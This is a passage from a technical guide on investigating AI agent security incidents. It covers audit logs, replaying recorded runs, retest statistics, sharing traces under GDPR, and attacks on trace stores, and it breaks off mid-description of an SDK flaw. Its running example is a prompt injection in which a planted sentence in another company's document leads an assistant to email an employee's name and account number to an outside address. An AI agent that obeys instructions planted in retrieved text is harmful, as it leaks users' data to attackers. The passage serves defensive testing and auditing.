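Downloading the log can introduce gaps. Suppose Alder collects entries once an hour. If an event from 10:59 reaches the feed after Alder has collected the entries for 10:00 to 11:00, the next batch won't include it either, because that batch starts at 11:00. Anthropic recommends overlapping the periods by a few minutes or checking older periods again.

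The feed contains no entry when a customer's retention policy deletes a chat automatically, so a missing deletion event is also weak evidence that the chat still exists.

Records from outside the vendor's log can reduce the uncertainty. If the assistant reads files from Alder's own document store, the store's log may show accesses that are missing from the vendor's log. Anthropic also offers inference hooks, which send each covered prompt to the customer's own server before it reaches the model. Alder could record those prompts and compare them with the transcripts.

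### Why general logs leave out message text

Microsoft separates identifiers from message text for good reason. Administrators search the general audit log, monitoring software copies it to other systems, and some entries are kept for years. Prompts can contain medical details, passwords or legal advice that few of those readers need. Anthropic warns that it doesn't mask credentials or personal data in session transcripts. If the general log holds only identifiers, a company can find out who used an assistant and which files it read without exposing everyone's conversations. An investigator with a specific reason can then request the text of one message.

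This arrangement fails if the text disappears before the entry does. The Activity Feed keeps entries for six years, but according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, the text of a chat lasts only until the limit set by the customer's policy or until the user deletes the chat, whichever comes first. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft promises only that its tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text". An investigator could therefore have proof that a conversation took place but no way to find out what the assistant disclosed. A company that expects to need the text should export it to a restricted archive while it still exists.

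## Replaying a recorded execution to reproduce and retest a flaw

A company that runs its own application can use a trace to run the recorded request again, which a vendor's audit log rarely allows. Replay means rerunning the request with some or all of the recorded results in place of live ones. A tester might replay the Alder request to see whether the stray email recurs, to find the step that caused it, or to check a fix.

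### Full replay, partial replay and fresh runs

| Procedure | What comes from the record | What runs live | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Every model response and tool result | The ordinary code between them | Whether that code does the same thing with the same results |
| Partial replay | Some model responses and tool results | The steps under test, and usually the steps after them | Whether a change to one step changes the outcome, given the same history |
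| Fresh run | Only the original input | Everything | How often the flaw occurs in the current application |

In a full replay of the Alder request, no model runs. The record supplies the model's request to email records@example.net, and the tester can see whether the application's code again passes it to the email function. This can show that the surrounding code repeats the failure, but not that a changed model would. If the operator had switched to a model that ignores planted instructions, the replay would still contain the old model's request.

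*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a partial replay that tests a new model by giving it the tool results from an earlier run. A tester could use this method to check, without running any tools, whether the new model still requests the email after reading the Birch chunk. The method stops working once the new model makes a different tool call, because the record has no result for that call. The paper also uses "replay" for a read-only walk through the record, which can't test a model because it doesn't run anything.

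### Why fresh runs differ, even at temperature zero

A model generates text one token at a time by scoring the possible next tokens. Most applications then pick one at random, favoring those with higher scores, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) show how a small difference can grow in an agent. A few different tokens can turn a request to look up an order into a request to escalate the case, and every later step then starts from a different result.

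*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often two runs follow the same path. Let κ be the highest probability that any one random decision comes out the same way twice. Two runs with *L* such decisions then agree on all of them with probability at most κᴸ. If κ is 0.95 and there are 50 decisions, the limit is less than 8%.

Runs at temperature zero often differ on a shared server, even though the program always picks the highest-scoring token. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that slight change can alter which one the program picks.

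Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the server used calculation routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

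The model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang support such routines, but *LLM-42* (2026) finds them too slow for most live services. It suggests that this is why operators largely confine them to debugging and verification. A tester who hosts the model can switch them on, but a customer of a model provider usually can't. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also affect the output, especially for reasoning models, where an early difference can change the whole chain of thought.

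Setting a seed, the starting number for a program's random choices, doesn't make a hosted model's output reliably repeatable. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, which covers 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed seeds, hosted models repeated their own output only 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for locally run models. The differing answers were close in meaning, but in an agent, such answers can still contain different recipients or file names.

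Model settings do not control the rest of the application. Between two runs, someone may edit a document, a web page may change, or a tool may time out.

### Four conditions for a sound replay

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which records an agent's run and replays it up to a chosen step. The paper gives four conditions under which the replayed part matches the original. For each condition, the table compares what a recording must contain with what OpenTelemetry's generative-AI fields contain by default.

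| Condition | What the recording needs | What default tracing keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same | The user's request, the initial contents of memory and data stores, the code version, the model settings, the system instructions and the tool definitions | The model's name and settings such as temperature, with the seed if the request included one |
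| Given the same state and results, the application's own code always does the same thing | Any clock readings and random numbers that the code uses | The start and end time of each span |
| The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run | The full text of each response and result, and the order of steps that ran in parallel | Tool names, token counts, the reason the model stopped, and times |
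| Replay returns a recorded result only if the new request matches the recorded one in content and position | The full messages and arguments of every request | The approximate order of steps, without their content |

Default tracing therefore falls short on all four. Content capture adds most of the missing text, but a shortened or redacted message can still fail the comparison in the last row. The starting state is also usually missing, because it isn't part of any step. An operator who wants to replay incidents needs a recorder designed for replay in place before they happen.

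SymTrace stops at the first request that doesn't match its record. This is safer than searching ahead for a similar entry, which could combine results from two different points in the run.

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks, with the model at temperature zero. Running the whole task again reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts. Replaying the steps before the failure and running the rest live reproduced it in 80.78%. The rate was below 100% because the failing step itself ran live. In one case, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests.

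In 71% of these replays, SymTrace reused only two or three steps, and its advantage over a complete rerun was 9.8 percentage points. With nine or more reused steps, the advantage was 25.7 points, so a good recording helps most when an agent's incident is long.

### Deciding whether a replay matches the original

Liu and Lu (2026) show in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* that whether a replay reproduces the original run depends on what the tester compares. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without a model. One version set the random seed once, and the other reset it before every step. They accepted a replay only if two separate attempts both matched the original.

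| What had to match | Accepted, seed set once | Accepted, seed reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The strictest comparison rejected 29 replays in the first column. In 25 of them, the printed text differed trivially because login tokens had different expiry times. Of those 25, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other ran out of time. The loosest comparison accepted four replays that had left different data in the database.

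Even the strictest comparison missed a difference that a security tester would care about. In one case, Liu and Lu ran the same extra program on both versions after they had passed every check. The program logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. One version accepted the token and added a playlist record. The other refused it because repeated logins had produced the same token, so logging out had cancelled it. The checks hadn't covered the list of cancelled tokens.

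Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar gap in snapshots, which omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. They restored 24 snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but the restored runs differed from the live run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Adding the missing position to the snapshots made all 24 match the live run.

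The final grade was the same in all those runs, so a tester who compared only outcomes would have seen a perfect replay. The experiment shows that agreement between copies is a poor check, because all the copies can share the same omission. It doesn't show how often such omissions change an agent's behaviour, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program instead of a language model.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) shows that runs of real models can also differ and still get the same verdict. Its clinical agents repeated each task five times. In 38 groups of runs, the agent's orders differed but the verdict stayed the same, and in 36 of those groups all five runs failed. For a security finding, a tester should compare the events the finding depends on, such as the retrieved documents, the tool, its arguments and any authorization decision. The tester should do this on an unmodified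 replay before changing anything.

### Testing a code fix with cut-point replay

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that turns a recorded incident into a repeatable test. Developers mark each place where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and the system saves the input and output each time. In cut-point replay, a tester chooses which of these steps run live with new code, and the system uses the saved outputs for the rest.

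Chawla and Koul built six incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. The incidents include an email sent to too wide an audience, a payment to a substituted account and a deleted production file. In another, a customer wanted to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the tool interpreted the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The fix for each incident was a check inside the tool, such as a list of permitted email recipients.

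The replay took the first model call from the record and ran the rest live. In all six incidents, the test failed the old code and passed both the fixed code and code with harmless edits. A comparison test took every result from the record, and it failed the fixed code as well because the tool never ran. A full replay also can't test a fix inside a tool, because it never runs the tool.

Full replay also gave identical results in 20 repetitions. This shows that the replay mechanism works, but the models were simulated, so it was not tested against a real model's variation.

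To check whether the tests would detect a broken fix, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥". The cut-point tests caught 51 of these changes, and the comparison test caught none. Of the 141 changes that both missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details such as a status label. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but some of the 110 could matter for an input that the recording doesn't contain.

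Chronicle matches steps more loosely than SymTrace does. It stops if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect changes in the order of steps. A step that developers forgot to mark runs live without any warning.

### Changing one step to find the cause

*Causal Agent Replay* uses partial replay to find the step that caused a bad outcome. It keeps the actions before a chosen step as recorded, lets the same model decide that step again, and runs the agent forward many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the original decision contributed to it.

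Replaying a step also reruns every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because the decisive step after it may come out differently. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. In the Alder request, that would probably be the first model call, and the email function would only have carried out the decision made there.

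The method can also edit the conversation, force an action, switch the model or replace a tool result, for example with a copy of the Birch chunk that lacks the planted sentence.

Sometimes a failure occurs only when two steps combine. Changing either step prevents it, so testing one step at a time assigns full responsibility to each. *Causal Agent Replay* divides responsibility by averaging each step's effect over many combinations of fixed and repeated steps. In an artificial example with a known answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to a third.

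The method has been validated only on that example and one other artificial case, and the demonstrations use mocked tools. The paper also proposes reporting an action-match rate, which is how often a replayed model repeats the recorded action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that it gives no figure for this rate and doesn't compare restored runs with live ones. The reasoning behind the method is sound, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works on real agents.

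### Running a replay safely

Any step that runs live during a replay can repeat the original harm. If a tester replayed the Alder request with a working email function, the employee's name and account number would go to the unknown address a second time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* notes that LangGraph's "time travel" feature resumes against live systems. A tester who uses it to replay a recorded incident could therefore repeat a real payment or deletion.

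Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for any live tool that can destroy something. Liu and Lu ran their main replays in containers without network access. For email, a test mail server that accepts every recipient and forwards nothing is better than changing the recipient's address, because the recipient check still receives the same input as in the incident.

A replay can make a fix look effective when it isn't. If the login token in the recording has expired, the mail provider will refuse the request whatever the new code does. The provider may also ignore a request that reuses the original idempotency key. Running the old code in the same setup exposes both problems, because the old code should still send the message. Chronicle removes secrets from its recordings, so live steps need test credentials. The recordings may also contain personal data.

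Replaying the recorded result of a successful action doesn't recreate the action's effect. Suppose an agent creates a support ticket and then updates it. If the replay takes the first result from the record but runs the update live, the update will fail because the ticket doesn't exist in the test system. The tester has to restore the ticket before running the update and confirm that the restoration worked. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, the program kept using the data in memory and gave no error.

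### How many clean runs a retest needs

An attack that works only some of the time will often fail by chance, so one clean run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. When they repeated failed runs in full, 6.90% succeeded within three attempts, again without a fix.

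If an attack succeeded in a share *p* of runs before the fix, and the fix did nothing, then:

chance of *n* clean runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2 on each run, the chance that it fails every time is 5.5% over 13 runs and 4.4% over 14, so a tester needs 14 clean runs to get below 5%. Attacks that succeed less often require many more runs.

| Success rate before the fix | Clean runs needed to get below 5% |
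|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the tester knows *p*, but *p* is an estimate. If an attack succeeded in four of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 8% to 42%. A cautious tester would use the lower end, which requires 36 clean runs instead of 14.

The runs also have to be independent. If the application caches its first answer, all 14 runs may return that answer, in which case they count as a single run. The same applies at temperature zero on a server that always gives identical output for the same input.

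The fix must be the only difference between the runs before and after it. A model provider might update its model in the meantime, or an editor might remove the planted text. Running the old version alongside the new one helps detect such changes, because the attack should still succeed against the old version at about the same rate as before.

Fourteen clean runs are evidence that the attack's success rate has fallen, but they are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

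The calculation does not hold against an attacker who adapts, because *p* applies only to one attack text and one version of the application. Once a fix blocks that text, the attacker will write another, and the clean runs are no evidence about the new one. The VeriGrey results showed that a defence that works well against a weaker attack tool may barely affect a stronger one. Some of the retest should therefore use new attack texts, ideally from a search that has access to which tools each attempt reached.

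### Retesting a fix for the Alder email

Suppose the software firm changes its email function to send only to addresses that each customer has approved. Before the fix, a test copy of the application with the planted Birch document sent the stray email in four of 20 runs. The tester could then proceed as follows:

1. Replay the original run in full and check that the documents, the tool and the recipient match the trace.
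2. Supply the search results and the first model response from the record, and run the email function live with a test mail server. The old function should send the message and the new one should refuse. The final model call also has to run live, because its recorded input contains the result "sent".
3. Edit the recorded arguments and run the new function again. It should refuse an approved recipient with an unapproved address in copy, and an address whose domain only begins like an approved one. It should still send an ordinary message to an approved address.
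4. Make fresh runs with the planted document, including versions with a reworded instruction, and count both the emails the model requested and the emails the test server received.

The recipient check is ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same address, so one run of step 2 is enough to show that it blocks the recorded email. The retest arithmetic would matter more if the firm had instead told the model to ignore instructions in documents, because the model might still obey the planted text occasionally. Step 2 couldn't test that fix because it replays the model's recorded response.

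Both counts in step 4 are necessary. If the model requests the email in four of 20 runs and the function refuses each time, the fix has worked four times. If the model never requests it, 20 clean runs don't show whether the function would have refused.

The firm also has to fix the search that returned Birch's document to an Alder user, and that fix can hide a fault in the recipient check. Once a permission filter removes the document from the results, the stray emails stop whether or not the check works. The tester can avoid this by putting the planted instruction in one of Alder's own documents, which the filter should let through.

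## Sharing traces with assessors without exposing users

Outside assessors need permission to read an operator's traces before they can search or replay them. Content capture makes a trace more useful as evidence but also fills it with other people's data.

### What a full trace discloses

When content capture is on, the Alder trace contains the employee's question, name and account number, and a passage from a private Birch document. If the firm also records system instructions and tool definitions, the trace shows how the firm built the assistant. If the email function takes a login key as an argument, the trace contains a working credential.

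Security monitoring can add to the risk of exposing users. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking raw prompts, retrieved text and tool outputs for planted instructions. An operator who stores all that text for later checks has more user data to withhold from an assessor and protect from thieves.

El Yagoubi and colleagues examined agents' tool arguments and logs in 100 scenarios for each of five models. The agents put unnecessary private data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of scenarios. Such data appeared more often in the logs, which included the models' reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it appeared in tool arguments in 74% of scenarios and in logs in 85%. An operator who removes tool arguments from a trace but leaves the reasoning may therefore still disclose most of the private data.

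Filtering the application's answers doesn't remove sensitive data from the trace. In a test without attacks, an output filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% of runs to 1%, but the rate for internal messages and shared memory stayed at 31%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tried to keep the data out of those internal channels by filtering out private fields the task didn't need. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% of 120 scenarios, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. An operator could run such a filter permanently, but switching it on only for an assessment would change the application under test.

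### Who may object

| Party | Likely objection | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| User | A stranger reads messages written to get support | Data-protection law |
| Customer company | A stranger reads its documents and its employees' data | Data-protection law for personal data, and its contract with the operator for the rest |
| Operator | The assessor learns its instructions and methods | No duty to share them unless a law or contract creates one |
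| Model vendor | The assessor sees confidential details of its service | Its contract with the operator, if that restricts disclosure |

A user's objection in Europe would rest mainly on Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The regulation also bars later uses that are incompatible with the purpose for which an organization collected the data. An Alder employee who asked about settings did so to get help, but the firm can argue that a security test protects the same service and is therefore a compatible purpose. It would struggle to show that a tester needed six months of conversations if 50 test requests would be enough.

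Article 5 also limits how long an organization may keep data in a form that identifies people (privacy-regulation.eu, *Dossier for "Data Minimisation" (Demo)*). Keeping every trace in case an assessor wants it is hard to reconcile with that limit.

The regulation distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which acts on a controller's behalf. Alder and Birch are probably the controllers of the personal data in their accounts, and the software firm is their processor. A tester hired by the firm to read real traces would usually be a further processor. Article 28 of the European Union regulation then imposes these duties:

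- The firm may process the data only on the customer's documented instructions.
- It needs the customer's written authorization before it engages the tester. If the customer has given a general authorization, the firm must announce the tester so that the customer can object.
- The firm's contract must put the tester under the same data-protection duties, including confidentiality. If the tester breaches them, the firm remains liable to the customer.
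- When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses.

Under Article 29 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who works under a controller or processor and has access to personal data may use it only on the controller's instructions. A tester who kept the traces to train a detection product would be choosing a new purpose for the data, and would therefore count as a controller for that use under Article 28.

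If Alder hires the assessor instead, the firm is legally required to allow and contribute to the assessor's audits. This gives the assessor a basis for requesting evidence, although the audits concern the firm's duties under Article 28, which doesn't mention traces. The assessor still has no right to Birch's data, so the firm would have to hide the Birch passage while showing that it belonged to another customer.

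### An experiment on repair and disclosure

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured whether a shared trace can support this kind of comparison without identifying the customer. They built three data-processing workflows with invented customers. One selects a customer's records from a file and delivers them, one reconciles customers' totals, and one adds up transactions for a report. The researchers then introduced seven kinds of fault:

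- wrong adapter settings
- outdated references
- incomplete reads
- the wrong way of writing output
- changed amounts
- another customer's records in place of the right ones
- a mixture of customers' records

The main test had 240 runs, 210 with a fault and 30 without.

For every run, Xu and colleagues prepared 15 versions of the trace for sharing, called exports. One was the original trace. Four were cleaned with text patterns, a list of fields to delete, or the redaction tools Scrubadub and Presidio. Four kept only summaries or metadata. Three contained comparison facts, the results of comparisons the operator's software makes before removing identities. The last three replaced identifiers with tokens or pseudonyms.

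A diagnostic program read each export and could propose a change to the workflow's settings. Separate software applied the change to a copy of the workflow, reran the copy and checked the output. An attack program read the same export and tried to identify the requested customer from a list of 32. The study could therefore compare how useful the exports were and how much they disclosed on the same runs.

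In one run, the request was for customer A's 64 records, but the workflow delivered 16 records belonging to customer B.

| Export | Evidence about ownership | Output after diagnosis | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The request names A and the records name B | A's 64 records | A exposed, but tied with two other customers |
| Text patterns | Placeholders instead of both identifiers | B's 16 records | A identified |
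| Deleted fields | Both identifiers missing | B's 16 records | A exposed, but tied with B |
| Comparison facts | No record belongs to the requested customer | A's 64 records | No match |
| Execution-scoped pseudonyms | The request and the records have different pseudonyms | A's 64 records | No match |

The diagnostic program didn't need A's name to make the repair. It set the filter to "requested", and the software that ran the workflow looked up the customer in the original request.

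Execution-scoped pseudonyms stay the same throughout one run and change in the next. The software that prepares the export derives each pseudonym from the original identifier and a secret key. In the Alder trace, the employee's company might become `T-71` and the owner of the third chunk `T-18`. An assessor could then see that the search returned another company's document. With comparison facts, the export would instead contain an entry such as "document owner matches user's company: no".

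### Why pattern-based redaction failed

| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer uniquely identified, of 240 runs | Customer's full identifier or email found, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Text patterns | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Deleted fields | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
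| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution-scoped pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty of the faulty runs would have had a correct output without any repair.

The text patterns matched email addresses, account keys, phone numbers, social security numbers and login keys. Replacing these removed the identifiers that the diagnostic program needed to compare the requested customer with the owner of the records, so the program missed all 60 ownership faults. It also missed 10 of the 30 faults in amounts, because it could no longer select the requested customer's rows and add them up. These 70 faults account for the whole drop from 210 faults found to 140.

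The patterns also missed identifiers in other forms. The workflows' notifications contained email addresses inside web links, in encoded headers, split across fields, or with "at" and "dot" written out. Other information about the customer remained in filter settings and transaction keys. An attack that searched for identifiers in a few common encodings identified the customer in 49 of 240 runs. An improved attack, which also converted spelled-out addresses back to their usual form and accepted fragments of identifiers, succeeded in 225.

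The original trace contained the requested customer's full identifier or email in every run, but the attack identified the customer only 65 times from it, compared with 225 times from the redacted trace. The original's count was lower only because it often exposed other customers too, and the attack counted a tie as a failure. Redaction removed many of the competing names and left the requested customer as the only good match, so the higher count doesn't mean that redaction disclosed more.

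Pattern matching also misses many leaks phrased in ordinary language. On 1,000 labelled passages in AgentLeak, searches for planted markers and standard formats found only 18% of the leaks. Many of the others were paraphrases, such as a sentence about treatment for diabetes in place of a diagnosis code. Adding a language model raised the share to 93.4%, but that model has to process the private text. If another company hosts the model, the operator is sharing the text with that company too.

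Redaction does less damage when the assessor's question doesn't depend on users' identities. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for working out which agent wrote each part of a transcript. Replacing names, emails and similar details with placeholders had almost no effect on the method's performance, apart from a small drop in two of the six-agent arrangements.

### A second diagnostic program

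The first program might have scored perfectly because it used the same vocabulary as the comparison facts, so Xu and colleagues tested a separately written program on another 48 runs, 42 of them faulty. It produced a correct output for all 42 faulty runs with either the original trace or execution-scoped pseudonyms, for 39 with comparison facts, and for 28 with either text patterns or deleted fields.

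Two of the three losses with comparison facts came from a wrong delimiter, the character that separates columns in a file. The export included the resulting error but left out the delimiter setting. In the third, the facts correctly showed that the records belonged to the wrong customer, but also that the amounts differed, so the program tried to correct both. It found two equally good plans and chose neither, although either would have fixed the ownership fault.

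Xu and colleagues had decided in advance to accept at most two losses, so comparison facts narrowly failed their standard. Pseudonyms preserve more evidence because recipients can make comparisons that the operator didn't think of. Comparison facts also require more trust, because if the operator's software compares the wrong fields, the assessor receives a wrong answer and can't check it.

### What counts and repeated pseudonyms disclose

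None of the 15 exports protected against an attacker who knew how many rows each customer had, because the traces recorded the number of rows the filter selected. In 97 of 240 runs under every policy, only one customer had that number of rows, so the count identified the customer. Similarly, a trace showing that a search covered 4,112 documents would identify Alder to anyone who knew the size of its collection.

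Removing seven counters from the comparison-fact export stopped the attack in all 240 runs. The first program still produced a correct output in all 210 faulty runs. Xu and colleagues didn't test the second program on this smaller export.

Traces can also reveal that they concern the same customer. The study scored how well an attack identified pairs of traces with the same customer and input data, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation from other pairs. The attack scored 1 in all three workflows when pseudonyms stayed the same across the whole set of traces. It scored 0.50, 0.88 and 0.96 with execution-scoped pseudonyms, and 0.50, 0.88 and 0.66 with comparison facts.

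When an attack takes two requests, an assessor may need to know that both came from one account. Pseudonyms that change with each execution hide this. As a compromise, an operator could keep pseudonyms constant within a conversation, but the study didn't test that approach.

### From faults to attacks

Xu and colleagues tested faults, not attacks, and used invented data in three workflows they wrote themselves. The pseudonym software was written for the same identifier formats that the attack searched for, so the zeros in the table show that it covered those formats. A real trace might contain a nickname, a job title or an unusual complaint that identifies someone just as well.

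A smaller test used traces from agents run by Qwen2.5-3B, a small and now old language model. With comparison facts, the diagnostic program again found all 36 ownership faults, and the attack identified no customers. With text patterns, the program found none of the faults, and the attack identified the customer in 113 of 144 runs. The result also holds for traces with model-written text, but the experimenters still introduced the faults.

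The wrong-customer result also applies well to unauthorized retrieval, which likewise depends on whether two owners match. For the stray email, the firm could state that the recipient's address appears in a retrieved document, doesn't appear in the employee's question, and isn't on the approved list. These facts would support most of the finding without disclosing the address. The assessor would still have to read the passage to confirm that the document contained an instruction.

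Facts cover only the comparisons that someone chose beforehand. When Bob's planted instruction turned Alice's revenue figure into a meeting date, comparing the figure with the text of the reply would have found no match. Assessors looking for unknown attacks need the text of at least some traces.

### Whether pseudonymized traces are still personal data

The EU's highest court ruled on a case in which an EU body had sent the consulting firm Deloitte pseudonymized comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such data is not always personal data for the recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient can identify the people. But the EU body still had to tell the shareholders and creditors about the transfer, because that duty depends on what the sender knows when it collects the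 data.

The case arose under a separate regulation for EU bodies, so applying it to a private software firm is an inference. If the same reasoning applies, an assessor who can't identify anyone may not be handling personal data, but the firm should still have told its users that assessors might receive their data. A trace cleaned only with text patterns probably wouldn't count as non-personal data, given the 225 identifications.

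The law is still developing. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymization that respond to the ruling. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the board opposed a proposal to write parts of the ruling into the general regulation.

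### Protecting the operator's methods

Removing every customer's name would still leave the operator's own methods in the trace. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) measured how much another party could learn about such methods from traces. Their benchmark has 75 specialized tasks, such as analysing DNA sequences or calibrating control systems, with private instructions and scripts for each. Agents succeeded in 45.2% of runs without these materials and in 58.1% with them. With instructions that a model had reconstructed from the original traces, they succeeded in 53.9%, achieving about two-thirds of the gain.

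The RedAct system first prompts a language model to list the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and other details that need protection. A person removes duplicates from the list. A second model then rewrites the agent's messages and tool calls in general terms but keeps the final answer and the order of steps. Agents given instructions reconstructed from the rewritten traces succeeded in only 46.1% of runs, so nearly all the advantage was gone.

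RedAct kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the details the study counted as audit evidence, such as tool names, final answers and output fields. Two people rated 50 rewritten traces for audit usability, giving them an average of 6.48 out of 10. On their scale, 5 to 6 meant a reader could tell roughly what the agent did but couldn't locate specific errors, and 7 to 8 meant the main workflow was clear but some details were missing.

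RedAct can put steps in a trace that the agent never took, which is a more serious problem for a security assessment than the missing details. Its rewriting prompt instructs the model to leave no sign that anything was removed, and to replace sensitive code in a tool call with a generic version that still runs. An assessor could mistake the replacement for the command the agent executed. RedAct can also insert watermarks, which are extra steps meant to reveal later whether someone trained a model on the traces. In the paper's example, the rewritten trace begins with a check of the computer's software and a result, neither of which appears in the original.

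RedAct was designed for publishing traces to strangers, where hiding the edits makes some sense. An assessor should instead ask for traces with visible placeholders and no invented steps. The operator can also give the assessor a hash of each original trace at the start. If a finding is disputed, a third party can check the operator's original against the hash.

### Four ways to give an assessor access

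| Arrangement | Evidence lost | Trust in the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users in a test copy | Past incidents, and faults that exist only in live data | Moderate: the copy must match the live application |
| Supervised viewing of real traces | Large searches and a lasting copy of the evidence | Moderate to high: the operator controls what appears on the screen |
| Time-limited access to the trace store | Events outside the agreed period, and later rechecking | Low: the assessor searches directly, but the store must be complete |
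| Queries run by the operator | Context, and anything the assessor didn't think to ask about | High: the operator runs the query and reports the result |

A test copy with synthetic users is usually the best place to start, because the assessor can capture full content without reading any real person's messages. Chen and colleagues similarly collected full failure traces from benchmark tasks instead of customers' requests. The operator has to fill the copy with invented documents, because cloning the live database would bring the personal data with it. But a clean copy can lack the fault that matters, such as old files that an import tool uploaded without owner labels. The assessor should therefore compare the copy's software versions and access rules with those of the live system, and send the same harmless request to both.

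With supervised viewing, the assessor reads real traces on the operator's equipment and takes notes but no copies. The assessor still sees personal data, so the rules on instructions and confidentiality apply. The assessor should choose the traces, preferably by identifiers from a list made before the session, because an operator who chooses them can leave out unfavorable ones. The European Data Protection Board recommends secure processing environments and confidentiality arrangements as safeguards for scientific research, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. These safeguards would also suit supervised viewing.

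A time-limited account gives the assessor the most freedom to follow an unexpected lead, but it also exposes the most data. The assessor can still copy traces before the account expires. The operator can make the account read-only, limit it to one customer and a short period, and log each search. Before access ends, the two sides should agree which traces the operator will preserve as evidence and which copies the assessor must delete.

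The operator can run queries on the traces for the assessor, who might ask how many retrievals in July returned a document belonging to a company other than the user's. Only the count has to leave the operator's system, although a small count about a known customer can reveal information about them. To test the query, the assessor can first use test accounts to trigger 12 such retrievals on a test copy of the application and check that the query finds all 12. The operator could still alter the result on live data, so an assessor who suspects dishonesty needs direct access to the traces or an independent record.

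These arrangements work best in sequence. In the Alder case, the assessor could first reproduce the unauthorized retrieval and the stray email in a test copy. The firm could then count similar events in its live traces and give the assessor pseudonymized versions of the matches. Finally, with permission from Alder and Birch, the assessor could read the Birch passage that contained the instruction, under supervision and with the rest of the document hidden.

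## Trace stores and trace readers as targets of attack

Rules about what an assessor may read don't protect traces from an outsider who can log in to the trace store. In the Alder case, the trace store holds both customers' prompts and tool results, which the document store doesn't, as well as passages from the documents. An intruder could read those passages without passing the document store's permission checks.

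Permissions in a trace store can also be broader than in the systems that supply its data. Langfuse grants roles within a project, and MLflow, an open-source platform for machine-learning experiments and traces, grants permissions by experiment. If the software firm keeps all the assistant's traces in one project, anyone with permission to read Alder's traces can also read Birch's.

Many platforms that store traces also call models, for example to score an application's answers, so they store customers' keys for model providers too. An attacker who wants the traces or the keys can target the code that sends traces, the platform that holds them, or the person or model that reads them.

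### A header that redirected traces

Developers usually send traces with a software development kit (SDK), a library they add to the application. OSV's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25528, that let an outsider choose where LangSmith's SDK sent traces.

LangSmith can send copies of a trace to extra destinations, and one service can pass the list of destinations to the next in the baggage header. The SDK accepted that list without checking who had written it. The attack had three steps:

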